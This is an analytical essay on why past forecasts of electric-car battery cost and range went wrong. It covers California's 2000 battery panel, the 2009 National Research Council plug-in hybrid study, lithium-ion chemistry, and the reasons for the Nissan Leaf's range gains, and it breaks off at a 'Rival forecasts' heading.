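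However, the panel's price estimate was too low for the sales volume it assumed. Carmakers worldwide reached that volume, roughly 100,000 battery-electric cars a year, around 2013, when packs still cost over $600 per kWh in 2020 dollars. The panel's mistake was to expect the price to level off soon afterwards.

By 2020 the price per kWh had also fallen below the panel's acceptable cost, but carmakers had used the savings to fit bigger batteries. At $140 per kWh, a 30 kWh pack would have cost $4,200, well within the panel's upper limit of $5,000 (about $7,500 in 2020 dollars), but the Chevrolet Bolt's 66 kWh pack would have cost about $9,200. On the panel's test of fuel savings alone, a long-range electric car was still slightly too expensive in America in 2020. Buyers had other reasons to choose one, and some got subsidies.

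The panel was also right about the more distant future, although this part of its report was easy to overlook. The members wrote in their summary that progress on hybrid batteries, with better electric drives and lighter vehicles, might in the longer term make the electric car "a widely accepted product". Anderman repeated the passage in 2003 and said it still held. Nissan told the panel that, given several breakthroughs, zero-emission cars with better batteries or fuel cells might be ready for the market between 2020 and 2030.

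### How an estimate became a floor

The panel built up its lithium-ion price from the cost of materials. It asked established suppliers what the five most expensive components would cost in 2006, at a volume sufficient for 100,000 packs a year. It took a further 30% off the active materials in the electrodes to allow for progress, and added casing, electronics and small parts. The total was $156 per kWh. The panel then assumed that materials would make up 77% of the manufacturing cost, and that a quarter of the selling price would go to overheads, research, financing, taxes and profit:

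manufacturing cost = $156 / 0.77 = about $203 per kWh

selling price = $203 / 0.75 = about $270 per kWh

Two Japanese developers had independently projected about $275. The panel welcomed the agreement but admitted that it might be "somewhat fortuitous".

A strength of the method is that readers can see each assumption, and the panel chose several that favoured a low price. Because materials made up so much of the cost, the panel could reasonably conclude that better factories alone would not make batteries cheap. The later price confirms this, because the $156 for materials is about $235 in 2020 dollars, more than an entire pack cost in 2020. Even free labour and machinery could not have closed that gap, so most of the error must lie in the materials, where developers later found cheaper ingredients and got more energy from each kilogram.

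An estimate of this kind describes a particular design at the prices that suppliers can foresee. It is a floor only if the design stays the same and suppliers find no cheaper way to make the materials. In 2000 the panel limited its claim, saying that major innovations in materials were unlikely in the near term and that it did not expect prices much below $300 "in the foreseeable future". By 2003 the claim was firmer. Anderman reasoned that material costs were falling as projected but that "no breakthrough has occurred", meaning that developers had not replaced any of the expensive materials. He concluded that the old projections remained valid and called the resulting prices "ultimate".

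The lack of a breakthrough in three years is decent evidence about the next three but very weak evidence about the next seventeen, particularly for a technology that Anderman himself described as "still progressing at a rapid rate". He had also raised the cost estimates without noting the change. In 2000 the panel had expected a lithium-ion module to cost $270 at 100,000 packs a year. In 2003 he described $500 at that volume as the developers' optimistic view and gave $250 to $300 only for a million packs.

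Anderman's report already mentioned some of the developments that later lowered battery prices. He noted "considerable interest" in a positive electrode made with iron, the basis of LFP batteries. These would store less energy per kilogram but might be cheaper, safer and longer-lasting. He did not yet have enough data to judge them. He also reported that new Chinese factories had pushed the price of small NiMH cells below $200 per kWh. He thought NiMH packs would fall below his estimate only if production moved to China or somewhere equally cheap and nickel also became much cheaper. A forecaster can't put a number on every promising lead, but Anderman left his price range unchanged when he could have widened it downwards to allow for them.

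The panel also misjudged which industry would drive the cost of battery materials. It calculated that 100,000 car packs would need 3 million kWh of cells a year, less than half of what phones and laptops would use by 2006, and concluded that electric cars would be too small a market to bring material costs down. This was correct at 100,000 cars a year, but electric cars became the main use for these materials once production reached several million a year.

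### What the deadline did to research

Much of the American work on these batteries went through the United States Advanced Battery Consortium, which Chrysler, Ford and GM founded in January 1991, four months after California adopted its rule. Between 1991 and 1996 the consortium spent $189 million on six types of battery, including NiMH and lithium-ion. Half the money came from the US Department of Energy and half from industry.

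In its 1998 review of the consortium, the National Research Council found that California's deadline had narrowed the research. Setting goals, choosing projects and negotiating contracts took the first two years, which left about three before the cars were due on sale. The consortium therefore put developing existing science ahead of looking for new science. The council thought this reasonable in the circumstances, but it judged that 1998 had never been "a realistic date". With a deadline after 2000, the consortium could have pursued more new science to make key components better or cheaper. Its mid-term batteries were mainly meant to meet the rule, or to show a good-faith effort to do so.

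Lithium-ion, the eventual winner, was one of the six types, so the deadline did not exclude it. The council saw no reason to think more money would have sped up progress on the chosen batteries. But the deadline did displace basic research, including research on materials, and the 2000 panel attributed its high prices to expensive materials. The council credited scientific work on new electrode materials with part of the consortium's progress.

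The council's forecasts were too optimistic about the near term and too pessimistic about the longer term. It gave the work in progress "a significant chance" of meeting the consortium's commercial goals, which included 150 Wh/kg at $150 per kWh, early in the next decade. It was especially hopeful about a lithium polymer battery from Canada, but by 2003 that project had lost its contract with the consortium. Anderman presumed this was because of slow progress on battery life and poor prospects for lower cost. For the longer term, the council wondered whether the consortium's ultimate goals, 150 to 200 Wh/kg at no more than $100 per kWh, might be "insurmountable". Good lithium-ion packs met both the energy and cost goals by 2020, when $100 in 1991 dollars was equivalent to about $190.

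### Did interest shape the pessimism?

All six carmakers told the 2000 panel that electric cars would sell in far smaller numbers than the rule demanded. They had some evidence, since GM had cut the lease price of its EV1 substantially and gained few extra customers. Nissan argued that regulators should set limits on pollution and leave the choice of technology to industry. In 1995 the board's chairman, John Dunlap, had maintained that California could not meet federal air standards by 2010 without zero-emission vehicles. Supporters of the rule also credited it with benefits beyond the cars. *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate* (Burke, Kurani and Kenney, 2000), a report for the board, lists patents, research consortia and new uses for batteries among these benefits.

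Some supporters suspected that the pessimism was strategic. Eisler found evidence for this in the papers of Robert Stempel, a former head of GM, and of Stanford Ovshinsky, whose company Ovonic held the main NiMH patents. The papers suggest that GM's leaders used the electric car programme to undo the rule, by building a few sophisticated, expensive cars to show regulators that battery replacement was an intractable problem. In January 1994, an Impact with an Ovonic battery went more than 200 miles on one charge at GM's proving ground. Later that year, GM took 60% of a joint venture with Ovonic and kept control of manufacturing.

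This is good evidence about GM's motives but much weaker evidence that the panel's figures were wrong. The 200-mile test involved a light, very streamlined two-seater on a test track. GM expected the EV1 to go 75 to 140 miles in ordinary driving with a NiMH battery that made up nearly 40% of the car's weight. The panel got much of its data from companies with a stake in the outcome, since GM controlled one of the three NiMH developers and Toyota owned 40% of another. But SAFT, which belonged to neither, gave similar prices. Battery companies that wanted orders also had a strong incentive to quote low prices, yet their NiMH estimates broadly matched the carmakers'.

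The carmakers' reluctance to order batteries probably mattered more. Kalhammer called this a "Catch 22" because battery companies would not build large factories without large orders, so batteries stayed expensive and carmakers became even less willing to order them. He blamed this for Sony and the German company VARTA ending their leading lithium-ion car battery programmes in 1998. Shin-Kobe, which supplied Nissan's lithium-ion batteries, told the 2000 panel that its own suppliers were making little effort to cut costs because they doubted that a large market would appear.

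A forecast of high battery prices could therefore help keep them high, and so could the board's decision to relax the quotas. But the panel had already estimated that a pack would cost at least $9,500 even if carmakers ordered enough to meet the 2003 quota. Firm quotas would have made batteries cheaper by 2003, but probably not cheap enough.

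## How lithium-ion cars reached the range thought out of reach

By 2000 SAFT's lithium-ion module stored almost enough energy per kilogram for a 300 km car, but lithium-ion car batteries were still short-lived, not safe enough and far too expensive. Manufacturers dealt with these problems gradually over about twenty years, and also increased the energy stored per kilogram. Higher energy per kilogram accounts for roughly half of the gain in range since 2011. The rest came from heavier packs and from cars that use less energy per kilometre.

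### Inside the cell

In a lithium-ion cell, the positive electrode (cathode) and the negative electrode (anode) both store lithium, and a porous separator stops them from touching and short-circuiting. Charging moves lithium ions out of the cathode, usually a metal oxide or phosphate, and into the spaces between the carbon sheets of a graphite anode. Electrons can't cross the electrolyte between the electrodes, so they travel through the external circuit. When the car drives, the ions return to the cathode and the electrons flow back through the motor.

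The specific energy of a cell depends on its voltage, on how much charge each kilogram of electrode holds, and on how much of the cell's weight is electrode material. Both electrodes must hold the same charge, so the cell needs enough of each:

charge per kg of electrode material = 1 / (1/c + 1/a)

specific energy = voltage × charge per kg × active share

Here c and a are the charges, in ampere-hours, that a kilogram of cathode and a kilogram of anode can hold. An ampere-hour is the charge that a current of one ampere carries in an hour. The active share is the fraction of the cell's weight made up of materials that store lithium.

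Lithium-ion cells have a large advantage in voltage, at about 3.7 volts against 2 for lead-acid and 1.2 for NiMH. A modern nickel-rich cathode holds about 200 ampere-hours per kilogram and a graphite anode about 350. Paired, they hold 127 ampere-hours per kilogram of electrode material, which at 3.7 volts is 470 Wh/kg. An LFP cathode holds about 160 ampere-hours per kilogram at 3.2 volts, and the same calculation gives 350 Wh/kg.

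Real cells store much less. *Global EV Outlook 2026*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the latest cells at up to 265 Wh/kg for nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) cathodes and 205 for LFP. The active share is therefore a little under 60%. Most of the rest is metal foil, electrolyte, separator and casing, along with some electrode material that holds no usable charge.

The formula also shows why improving one electrode could not have been enough. An anode that held twice as much charge as graphite would raise the nickel cell's figure by only 22%, and a cathode twice as good would raise it by 47%. The 2000 panel made the same point about the alloy in NiMH cells. The 470 Wh/kg is a hard limit only for this pair of materials at this voltage. Silicon, for instance, holds roughly ten times as much charge per kilogram as graphite, but it swells and cracks as it fills with lithium, so manufacturers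 have so far mostly blended small amounts of it into graphite.

### Better cells, and who paid for them

Sony sold the first lithium-ion cells in 1991, for portable electronics. A laptop battery holds about 0.05 kWh, so at $1,000 per kWh it adds $50 to the price of the computer. At the same price, a 24 kWh car pack costs $24,000. Laptop and phone buyers could therefore pay for years of development that car buyers could not. According to the IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026), portable electronics still made up nearly half of world battery demand in 2015, but less than 5% in 2025.

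Sony's first cells had a cobalt oxide cathode and an anode of coke, a disordered form of carbon. Manufacturers switched to graphite, which holds more charge, and later replaced much of the cobalt with nickel, which lets more of the lithium leave the cathode on each charge. They also packed more material into the same steel can. By 2012 the best cells of the size used in laptops stored about three times as much energy per kilogram as those of 1991.

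| Year | Battery | Cell (Wh/kg) | Pack (Wh/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Sony's first cells | about 80 | – |
| 2008 | Tesla Roadster | about 180 | about 118 |
| 2011 | Nissan Leaf, 24 kWh | about 155 | 82 |
| 2012 | Tesla Model S, 85 kWh | about 240 | about 155 |
| 2018 | Nissan Leaf, 40 kWh | about 225 | 132 |
| 2020 | Chevrolet Bolt, 66 kWh | – | 153 |
| 2026 | Latest NMC cells | up to 265 | – |
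| 2026 | Latest LFP cells | up to 205 | – |

Nissan built the first lithium-ion cars in 1997 and 1998, but the Tesla Roadster was the first with a long range. It carried 6,831 cells of the size used in laptops and had an official range of 244 miles (393 km). Drivers could therefore buy a car with a useful range in 2008, but it cost about $100,000.

The best cells have improved surprisingly little since then, with the newest NMC cells storing only about 10% more than those in the 2012 Model S. Ordinary cars improved much faster because they had started with worse cells. *2011 Nissan Leaf*, a test report from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, lists a cathode made mainly of manganese oxide, which is cheap and stable but holds only about 110 ampere-hours per kilogram. As a result, the Leaf's whole pack stored less per kilogram in 2011 than SAFT's module had in 2000.

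Better cells let Nissan increase the capacity of its packs with little added weight. The 2011 and 2018 packs both have 192 cells. According to Car Hacking Wiki's *Lithium Ion Battery*, a page by enthusiasts who take these packs apart, the capacity of each cell rose from 32.5 to 56.3 ampere-hours, while the pack gained only 9 kg.

Cell makers also raised the share of active material by coating the electrodes more thickly. Each electrode is a layer of material on metal foil, and the foil weighs the same however thick the layer is. Thicker layers limit power, because ions take longer to cross them. This matters less in a big pack than in a small one, because the same demand is spread over more cells. The 2011 Leaf needed 80 kW from 24 kWh, or 3.3 kW per kWh. The 2026 Leaf has a 214-horsepower (160 kW) motor and a 75 kWh battery, according to the car site EV Pulse, so it needs only 2.1 kW per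 kWh.

A larger battery also helps cells last longer, because the car needs fewer full charges to cover the same distance. Over 100,000 miles, a car with a 73-mile range needs about 1,370 full charges, while one with a 303-mile range needs about 330. Cells also age when they aren't used, because the electrolyte reacts with the anode to form a film that traps lithium. Chemists found additives that make this film thinner and more stable, so that it protects the anode from further reaction.

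Heat speeds up battery wear. The industry magazine WardsAuto reports that air cooling led to some early wear in Leaf packs in hot climates, and that the 2026 model uses liquid cooling instead. Recurrent's *New EV Market Trends Report* finds that the average electric car keeps 95% of its range after five years. Recurrent sells data on electric-car batteries, but its figure is based on more than a billion miles of driving. The batteries California's panel had looked at mostly lasted two to four years in total.

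### Lighter packs and thriftier cars

The cells in the 2011 Leaf weighed about 150 kg, just over half of the 294 kg pack. The rest was module housings, the outer case, wiring and electronics. Many newer packs have no modules. In these "cell-to-pack" designs, the manufacturer fixes large flat cells straight into the case.

This change mattered most for LFP, whose cells store less energy per kilogram. If cells made up the same share of the pack's weight as in the old Leaf, a pack of today's best LFP cells would store about 107 Wh/kg. If cells make up three-quarters of the weight, the pack stores about 154 Wh/kg, which is above the 143 Wh/kg that a 400 kg pack needs for a range of 300 km. LFP therefore became suitable for long-range cars partly because engineers removed boxes from the pack.

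Carmakers also began designing cars around the battery instead of fitting batteries into cars designed for engines. A flat pack under the floor leaves room for more cells, and its smooth underside reduces drag. Better power electronics waste less energy between the battery and the motor, and a heat pump warms the cabin with less electricity than a resistance heater.

Some of these savings came quickly. Idaho National Laboratory's *2013 Nissan Leaf* lists an official range of 84 miles, up from 73 miles for the 2011 model, though both cars had batteries rated at 24 kWh. The newest Leaf goes 43% further than the longest-range version of the previous generation, with only 21% more battery capacity.

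### Where the extra range came from

The electric models on the official American list, which did not include the Roadster, had a median range of 68 miles (109 km) in 2011. The median reached 125 miles in 2018, according to *FOTW #1064, January 14, 2019* (2019), a weekly fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy. It was 259 miles in 2020, and the department's *FOTW #1375, December 30, 2024* (2024) reports a record 283 miles (455 km) for 2024. The 2022 Lucid Air, a luxury saloon, had the longest official range of any model, at 520 miles.

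The Leaf is a good car for separating the causes of this gain because Nissan has sold it from the beginning. Nissan's brochure for the 2026 model (Nissan, 2025) gives an official range of up to 303 miles (488 km), 4.15 times the original 73 miles. The weight of the new pack is missing, but at 160 Wh/kg, the earlier figure for a modern pack, a 75 kWh pack would weigh about 470 kg.

In the range formula, range rises in direct proportion to specific energy but more slowly with pack weight, because a heavier pack also makes the car heavier. The new pack is 1.59 times as heavy as the old one, which by the formula makes the whole car 1.14 times as heavy, so the extra weight multiplies the range by only 1.59 / 1.14, or 1.39. Any gain not due to specific energy or pack weight must come from efficiency, including better use of the battery's capacity.

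| Change from the 2011 to the 2026 Leaf | Multiplies range by | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Specific energy, from 82 to 160 Wh/kg | 1.96 | 47% |
| Pack weight, from 294 to about 470 kg | 1.39 | 23% |
| Efficiency and usable capacity | 1.52 | 29% |
| All together | 4.15 | |

(The factors multiply, so the shares compare their logarithms. Rounding leaves them 1% short of the total.)

The official energy ratings support the third row. The 2011 Leaf is rated at about 340 Wh per mile and the 2026 model at about 278, even though the formula predicts 14% higher use for the 2026 car because it is heavier. Together, the lower rating and the predicted increase account for a factor of 1.40. The remaining factor of 1.09 probably comes from usable capacity, as Idaho National Laboratory got only 21 kWh out of a 2011 pack rated at 24.

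The result depends on the assumed weight of the new pack. If the pack stores 140 Wh/kg, specific energy explains 38% of the gain, and if it stores 180 Wh/kg, it explains 56%. The Chevrolet Bolt provides a check because its pack is known to weigh about 430 kg. From the 2011 Leaf to the 2020 Bolt, the same method attributes 50% of the gain to specific energy, 22% to pack weight and 28% to efficiency. The split is almost the same, even though the two cars differ in shape as well as age.

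For American electric cars as a whole, efficiency did less to extend range. EPA (2026) reports that the average new electric car's energy efficiency improved until 2020 and has since fallen, mostly because the cars have grown larger. Recurrent's *What are the industry averages for range, battery size, and efficiency?* puts the average 2025 model at 92.6 kWh and 293 miles, which is 3.9 times the capacity and 4 times the range of the 2011 Leaf. At 160 Wh/kg, the pack would weigh about 580 kg. So specific energy and pack weight each roughly doubled, and carmakers used nearly all the gains in efficiency to move bigger and heavier cars.

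All of this required cheap cells, but not lithium-air or any of the other radically different batteries that researchers were promising. Around 2013, packs still cost over $600 per kWh, so a 75 kWh battery cost over $45,000, more than most whole cars. At the 2020 price of about $140 per kWh, it cost about $10,500. The weight formula had always allowed a heavier pack, and even in 2011 Nissan could have doubled the size of the Leaf's battery if buyers had been willing to pay for it.

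The prices of finished cars show the same change. The 2011 Leaf cost $32,780, according to Idaho National Laboratory, or nearly $47,000 in 2025 dollars. Green Car Reports gives a base price of $34,995 for the 2025 Chevrolet Equinox EV, which has an official range of 319 miles.

### How charging changed the requirement

Early forecasters assumed that a single charge had to cover a driver's whole trip, because recharging took hours. The 2011 Leaf took almost six hours to recharge on a home charging unit. It could also use the fast chargers then available, but each stop added few miles because the battery was small.

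EV Database's *Nissan LEAF Extended Range 75 kWh (MY26)* estimates that the 2026 model charges from 10% to 80% in 74 minutes at a 50 kW station and in 32 minutes at 150 kW. Nissan's figure is about 35 minutes. Charging from 10% to 80% adds about 210 miles of official range. On a 450-mile trip that starts with a full battery, the new car needs one such stop, while the 2011 car would have needed eight. Both would need more stops at motorway speeds.

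The faster a car charges, the less range it needs to be useful. The average battery-electric car sold worldwide now goes almost 380 km on a charge, according to the IEA, and that figure has levelled off in recent years. Average daily driving is around 40 km in many countries and 65 km in the United States. Even taxi drivers usually cover only 150 to 250 km a day. Carmakers could fit larger packs, as the Lucid Air shows, but most have put the money into lower prices or faster charging.

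### Sales and batteries in 2026

People worldwide bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of all new cars. This IEA total includes plug-in hybrids, which also have an engine. Battery-electric cars made up 65% of it, or about 16% of all new cars. The combined share of battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids was almost 55% in China, about 97% in Norway and just under 10% in the United States. The IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) reports a worldwide share of 24% for the first half of 2026 and forecasts 29% for the full year. Monthly sales had been falling, but AsiaOne's *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026) reports a recovery, helped by European demand and Chinese exports.

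LFP, the iron-based chemistry that Anderman noted in 2003, supplied over 55% of electric-vehicle battery capacity in 2025. LFP packs cost over 40% less per kWh than NMC packs on average, although that average includes grid batteries, which can be simpler. Most electric-car battery capacity therefore uses a chemistry that stores less energy per kilogram but costs less, a choice that would make little sense if range per kilogram were still the main obstacle.

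Sodium-ion cells take the same trade further. They work like lithium-ion cells but use sodium, which is far more abundant. The first car to use them appeared in China in late 2023. The IEA puts the latest sodium-ion cells at up to 175 Wh/kg, more than the cells in the 2011 Leaf, and estimates that they would give an average SUV a range of up to 350 km. At current lithium prices they struggle to compete with LFP, and factories have only about 1% as much capacity to make them as to make lithium-ion cells.

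Today's ranges do not depend on solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid and might store more energy and be safer. Versions with a soft polymer electrolyte are already on sale, but they have to run at 60 to 90°C, much like the lithium polymer batteries of the 1990s. Fully solid versions are still prototypes. The Chinese carmaker BYD plans to sell its first car with one from 2027 and to start mass production from 2030, while Toyota has announced a launch by 2028. The IEA expects fully solid batteries to stay in expensive cars until the first half of the 2030s.

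### What still falls short

Cold weather reduces range in two ways. Ions move more slowly in a cold cell, so it delivers less energy and charges more slowly, and the battery also has to heat the cabin. The 2026 Leaf uses about 7.7 kW at 50 km/h if it matches its official rating, so a heater that draws 3 kW would cut its range by 28%. At 100 km/h the loss would be about half as large, because the car covers more ground in each hour of heating. The forecasters of the 1990s were right to worry about this, and larger batteries have made the loss easier to live with but haven't removed it. Sodium-ion batteries may help, since the latest cells keep around 90% of their capacity at −40°C.

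Towing is harder because a tall trailer can double a vehicle's energy use. That would cut the 2024 median range of 283 miles to about 140, with a long charging stop after about every two hours on the motorway. Gasoline vehicles also lose range when towing, but they start with more and refuel in minutes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *FOTW #1221, January 17, 2022* (2022) gives a median range of 403 miles for gasoline vehicles of the 2021 model year, compared with 234 for electric ones.

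Price remains the most widespread problem outside China. In China, nearly 70% of the battery-electric cars sold in 2025 were cheaper than their gasoline equivalents, even before subsidies. In Germany, battery-electric cars still cost about 20% more on average, and in the United States electric SUVs cost just under 25% more. Americans bought 45% fewer electric cars in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, after federal tax credits ended, although some buyers had bought early to meet the deadline. Part of the price difference comes from the battery, since the IEA found that packs in China cost 30% less than in North America and 35% less than in Europe.

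## The 2009 forecast that battery prices would fall slowly

By the end of 2009 carmakers had settled on lithium-ion batteries, and the main doubt was their price. That December the National Research Council released a study of plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery for a set distance and then start a gasoline engine. The study's committee expected the price of a battery pack to fall by 36% between 2010 and 2020. It fell by 89% after inflation, according to the annual price survey by the energy research firm BloombergNEF (*Battery Pack Prices Cited Below $100/kWh for the First Time in 2020*, 2020).

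### The committee's numbers

The committee had 16 experts from industry, universities and consulting firms, according to Physics Today's *Obama, detroit push the limits of electric vehicle batteries* (2010). Michael Ramage, a retired ExxonMobil research executive, chaired it. The committee's main example, a car with 40 electric miles, closely resembled the Chevrolet Volt, which GM was about to launch. The example car needed 8 kWh to travel that distance. Deep charging and discharging wears cells out, so the committee assumed the car would use only half of its battery's capacity. The battery therefore needed a rated capacity of 16 kWh to provide 8 usable kWh, which made the price per usable kWh twice the price per rated kWh. People confused the two throughout the debate that followed. Prices here are per rated kWh unless marked as usable.

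The National Research Council's *Batteries and Battery Packs for PHEVs* (2010), the study's chapter on batteries, gives these estimates for the 40-mile car:

| | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack price, conservative | $1,000 | $638 | $575 |
| Pack price, probable | $875 | $560 | $500 |
| Pack price, optimistic | $625 | $400 | $360 |
| Pack specific energy, probable (Wh/kg) | 120 | 150 | 150 |

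At these prices, the 40-mile car would still cost $8,800 to $11,000 more to build than an ordinary car in 2030.

The US Department of Energy, which paid for much of the country's battery research, was aiming far lower. It wanted packs for such cars to cost $300 per usable kWh by 2014, down from over $1,000. The committee called the department's targets "extremely aggressive" and thought it unlikely that anyone would reach them by the target date "or even for a significant time beyond".

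The committee did hedge its forecast. It called future costs "quite uncertain", left technological breakthroughs out of its estimates, and advised reassessing in several years, when there would be some data from the first cars.

### What happened to the price

BloombergNEF has tracked pack prices since 2010. *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) reports that they fell 93%, from $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025, both in 2025 dollars.

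| Year | Dollars of that year | 2025 dollars (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,000 | 1,474 |
| 2011 | 800 | 1,142 |
| 2012 | 642 | 898 |
| 2013 | 599 | 826 |
| 2014 | 540 | 733 |
| 2015 | 350 | 474 |
| 2016 | 273 | 365 |
| 2017 | 209 | 272 |
| 2018 | 176 | 224 |
| 2019 | 156 | 196 |
| 2020 | 137 | 170 |
| 2021 | 132 | 157 |
| 2022 | – | 171 |
| 2023 | 139 | 147 |
| 2024 | 115 | 117 |
| 2025 | 108 | 108 |

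The early prices come from Soulopoulos's *Cost projections* (2018) and from the law firm White & Case (2019), which reprinted the series in 2018 dollars. Two Energy-Storage.news articles give later prices. *Average battery pack prices to drop below US$100/kWh by 2024* (2021) gives the price for 2021, and *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives those for 2023 and 2024. The 2022 price is calculated from the 14% fall that followed, as reported in BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Hit Record Low of $139/kWh* (2023). Prices have since risen, by 5% in 2026, according to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*.

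The average covers buses, scooters and grid storage as well as cars (DieselNet, *Li-ion battery prices fall despite rising metal prices*, 2025). That makes little difference here, because packs for battery-electric cars averaged $99 in 2025.

The committee's probable prices imply a fall of 4.4% a year from 2010 to 2020. BloombergNEF's average price fell by about 19% a year in the decade to 2020, and by 16% a year over the fifteen years to 2025. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde collected 85 published cost figures for *Analysis Shows Continued Industry-Wide Decline in Electric Vehicle Battery Costs* and found a similar fall of 16% a year from 2007 to 2020, ending at $144.

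The forecast looks worse after adjusting for inflation. In 2010 dollars, the average pack cost $560 in 2013, seven years ahead of the committee's probable forecast. In 2014 it cost just under $500, the probable price for 2030. In 2015 it cost about $320, below even the optimistic price for 2030.

The committee's error shrinks somewhat after allowing for the type of pack. A plug-in hybrid's small battery must still deliver plenty of power, so it needs thinner electrodes, with more foil per kWh. It also spreads the cost of its electronics and cooling over less capacity. *EV Everywhere Grand Challenge Battery Status and Cost Reduction Prospects* (Howell, 2012) gives Department of Energy targets of $190 per usable kWh for a 40-mile hybrid and $110 for a 300-mile electric car. These are about $152 and $99 per kWh of rated capacity, so the hybrid target is roughly 50% higher. Adding that premium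 to the 2020 average of $137 gives about $210. The committee's forecast of $560, or about $665 in 2020 dollars, was still about three times that.

The committee's forecast was much more accurate for specific energy. The committee expected progress to stop at 150 Wh/kg, and packs today store only slightly more. Tesla's Model S reached that level in 2012, eight years earlier than the committee had forecast for large packs. Packs became about 90% cheaper without storing much more energy per kilogram than the committee had forecast.

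### Testing the committee's reasons

The committee thought lithium-ion was already mature because factories were making over a billion cells a year for phones and laptops, so it expected little more gain from experience or scale. But each cell held only about 10 Wh, so a billion of them held 10 million kWh. New electric vehicles used 61 million kWh of batteries in 2017 alone, by Soulopoulos's figures. Measured in kilowatt-hours, the industry was still young. Cell prices halved between 2014 and 2018, according to Our World in Data.

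The recent trend seemed to support the committee. Lithium-ion prices had fallen by about 35% from 2000 to 2008, but by only about 5% after 2004. Prices of NiMH packs for hybrids had fallen by about 11% between 2000 and 2006 and then hardly changed. A forecaster had to take these slowdowns seriously, but four years is a short time to establish a plateau. In the series that White & Case reprinted, the price fell by only 8% in 2013 and 11% in 2014, and then by 35% in 2015.

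Materials made up about half the cost of a cell, and the committee didn't expect them to get much cheaper. Cells made up half the cost of the pack, so materials cost about $220 of the $875 per kWh. That is about $320 in 2025 dollars, three times the price per kWh of an entire pack in 2025. Materials must therefore have become much cheaper per kWh, partly because their prices fell and partly because each kWh needed less of them. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery pack prices reported below US$100/kWh for first time* (2020) describes a substantial drop in the cost of cathode materials from early 2018, and BloombergNEF's *Battery Pack Prices Fall As Market Ramps Up* (2019) credits cathodes that store more energy. Manufacturers could also switch materials. By 2025 LFP packs averaged $81 per kWh and NMC packs $128, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour*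 (2025), and the shift to LFP helped prices fall that year even though cobalt and lithium became more expensive. The committee was right that demand could push up the price of lithium, and expensive raw materials helped raise battery prices in 2022.

Even if materials had stayed at $220, they could not have kept a pack at $500. The forecast depended more on the packaging around the cells, which the committee assumed cost as much as the cells and would continue to until 2030. In 2025, cells for electric vehicles averaged $79 per kWh, which leaves about $20 for everything else in a battery-electric car's pack. Larger packs explain some of the drop per kWh, but the cost per car fell too. The committee estimated that the Volt's packaging cost $7,000, or about $10,300 in 2025 dollars. At $20 per kWh, the packaging for a 60 kWh battery costs $1,200. Carmakers had eliminated many of the parts that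 the committee expected them to keep buying.

In an appendix, *Estimation of Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs*, the National Research Council committee also argued that the need for durability could slow the fall in cost. Using more than half of a battery's capacity would save a lot of money but might wear out the cells. This was a sensible worry in 2009, when lithium-ion batteries typically lasted three or four years. Cells then improved enough to last even when cars used more of their capacity. The Department of Energy's *Electric Vehicle Battery Pack Costs in 2021 Are 87% Lower* (2021) treats $157 per usable kWh as equivalent to $143 per rated kWh, which implies that a car can use 91% of its battery. The committee had assumed 50% through 2030, so its cost forecast was even further off per usable kWh than per rated kWh.

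### When the $300 target was met

Whether developers met the target depends on what counts as meeting it. The target was for the cost of a pack in mass production, which the Department of Energy tracked with a model. Battery developers entered their latest designs, and the model estimated what each would cost at 100,000 packs a year. The department's *FY 2013 Annual Progress Report* (2014) gives $325 per usable kWh for 2013. Its *Plug-In Electric Vehicles* (2015) gives about $300, and another of its reports puts the total fall since 2008 at 73%, which implies about $270. By the department's measure, developers reached the target in about 2014 or 2015.

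Nobody could buy a pack at the modelled price in 2013, when the market average was $599 per rated kWh. By 2015 the leading manufacturers' packs cost about $300 per rated kWh, according to the clean transport research group ICCT (2016), and the market average fell below $300 in 2016. But the department's target was stricter, because it counted only the energy still usable at the end of the battery's life. The committee converted the target to $168 per rated kWh. Adjusted for inflation, average prices met that standard in 2018. Adding the premium for a small hybrid pack moves the date to about 2021.

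The committee was therefore right that carmakers would not be paying the target price in 2014, and a delay of four to seven years just fits "a significant time beyond". But its price forecasts implied a much longer wait, since even the optimistic $360 for 2030 was more than twice the target. The verbal judgement was a reasonably good guide, but the price forecasts would have badly misled anyone who used them to plan a factory.

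The fall in battery prices to $300 mattered less than many people had expected. In 2010 a Ford battery manager thought a 40-mile hybrid would make business sense at about that price. In 2015 the Department of Energy said $300 was about three times too high for plug-in cars to be cost-effective. Electric cars made up less than 1% of world sales in 2016, according to *Surprise — batteries got cheaper again last year* (McCarthy, 2026).

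### The quarrel over the Volt's battery

Most of the committee's critics disputed its estimate of the 2010 price. Mark Duvall directed electric-transport research at the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute and had access to carmakers' unpublished data. According to Green Car Reports, he said the committee had used old information and that the Volt's battery cost $1,100 per usable kWh, or $8,800 in total, rather than $1,750 per usable kWh, or $14,000. GM said its costs were "hundreds of dollars less" than $875 per rated kWh. Toyota, which was moving more cautiously into plug-in cars, called the committee's estimates "balanced and in line with our current view".

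After this first release, the committee added its appendix to explain the estimates, but did not change them. It had found published figures for current packs from $500 to $1,500 per rated kWh, so its estimate of $875 was well within that range. It had less evidence on the Volt. It took a $7,000 figure for the cells from press reports and doubled it to cover the rest of the pack.

Duvall was probably closer on the Volt. *Vehicle Battery R&D* (Howell, Duong and colleagues, 2011) gives the Department of Energy's estimate for the car's battery as about $10,000 in November 2011. The estimate was about $8,000 the following July. For the market as a whole, however, BloombergNEF's average for 2010 was $1,000 per kWh, so the committee's starting price was if anything too low. The forecast for 2020 would have been too high even with Duvall's figure. That figure equals $550 per rated kWh, and the committee's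 36% reduction would have brought it to about $350, while the actual average in 2020 was about $115 per kWh in 2010 dollars.

### Rival forecasts

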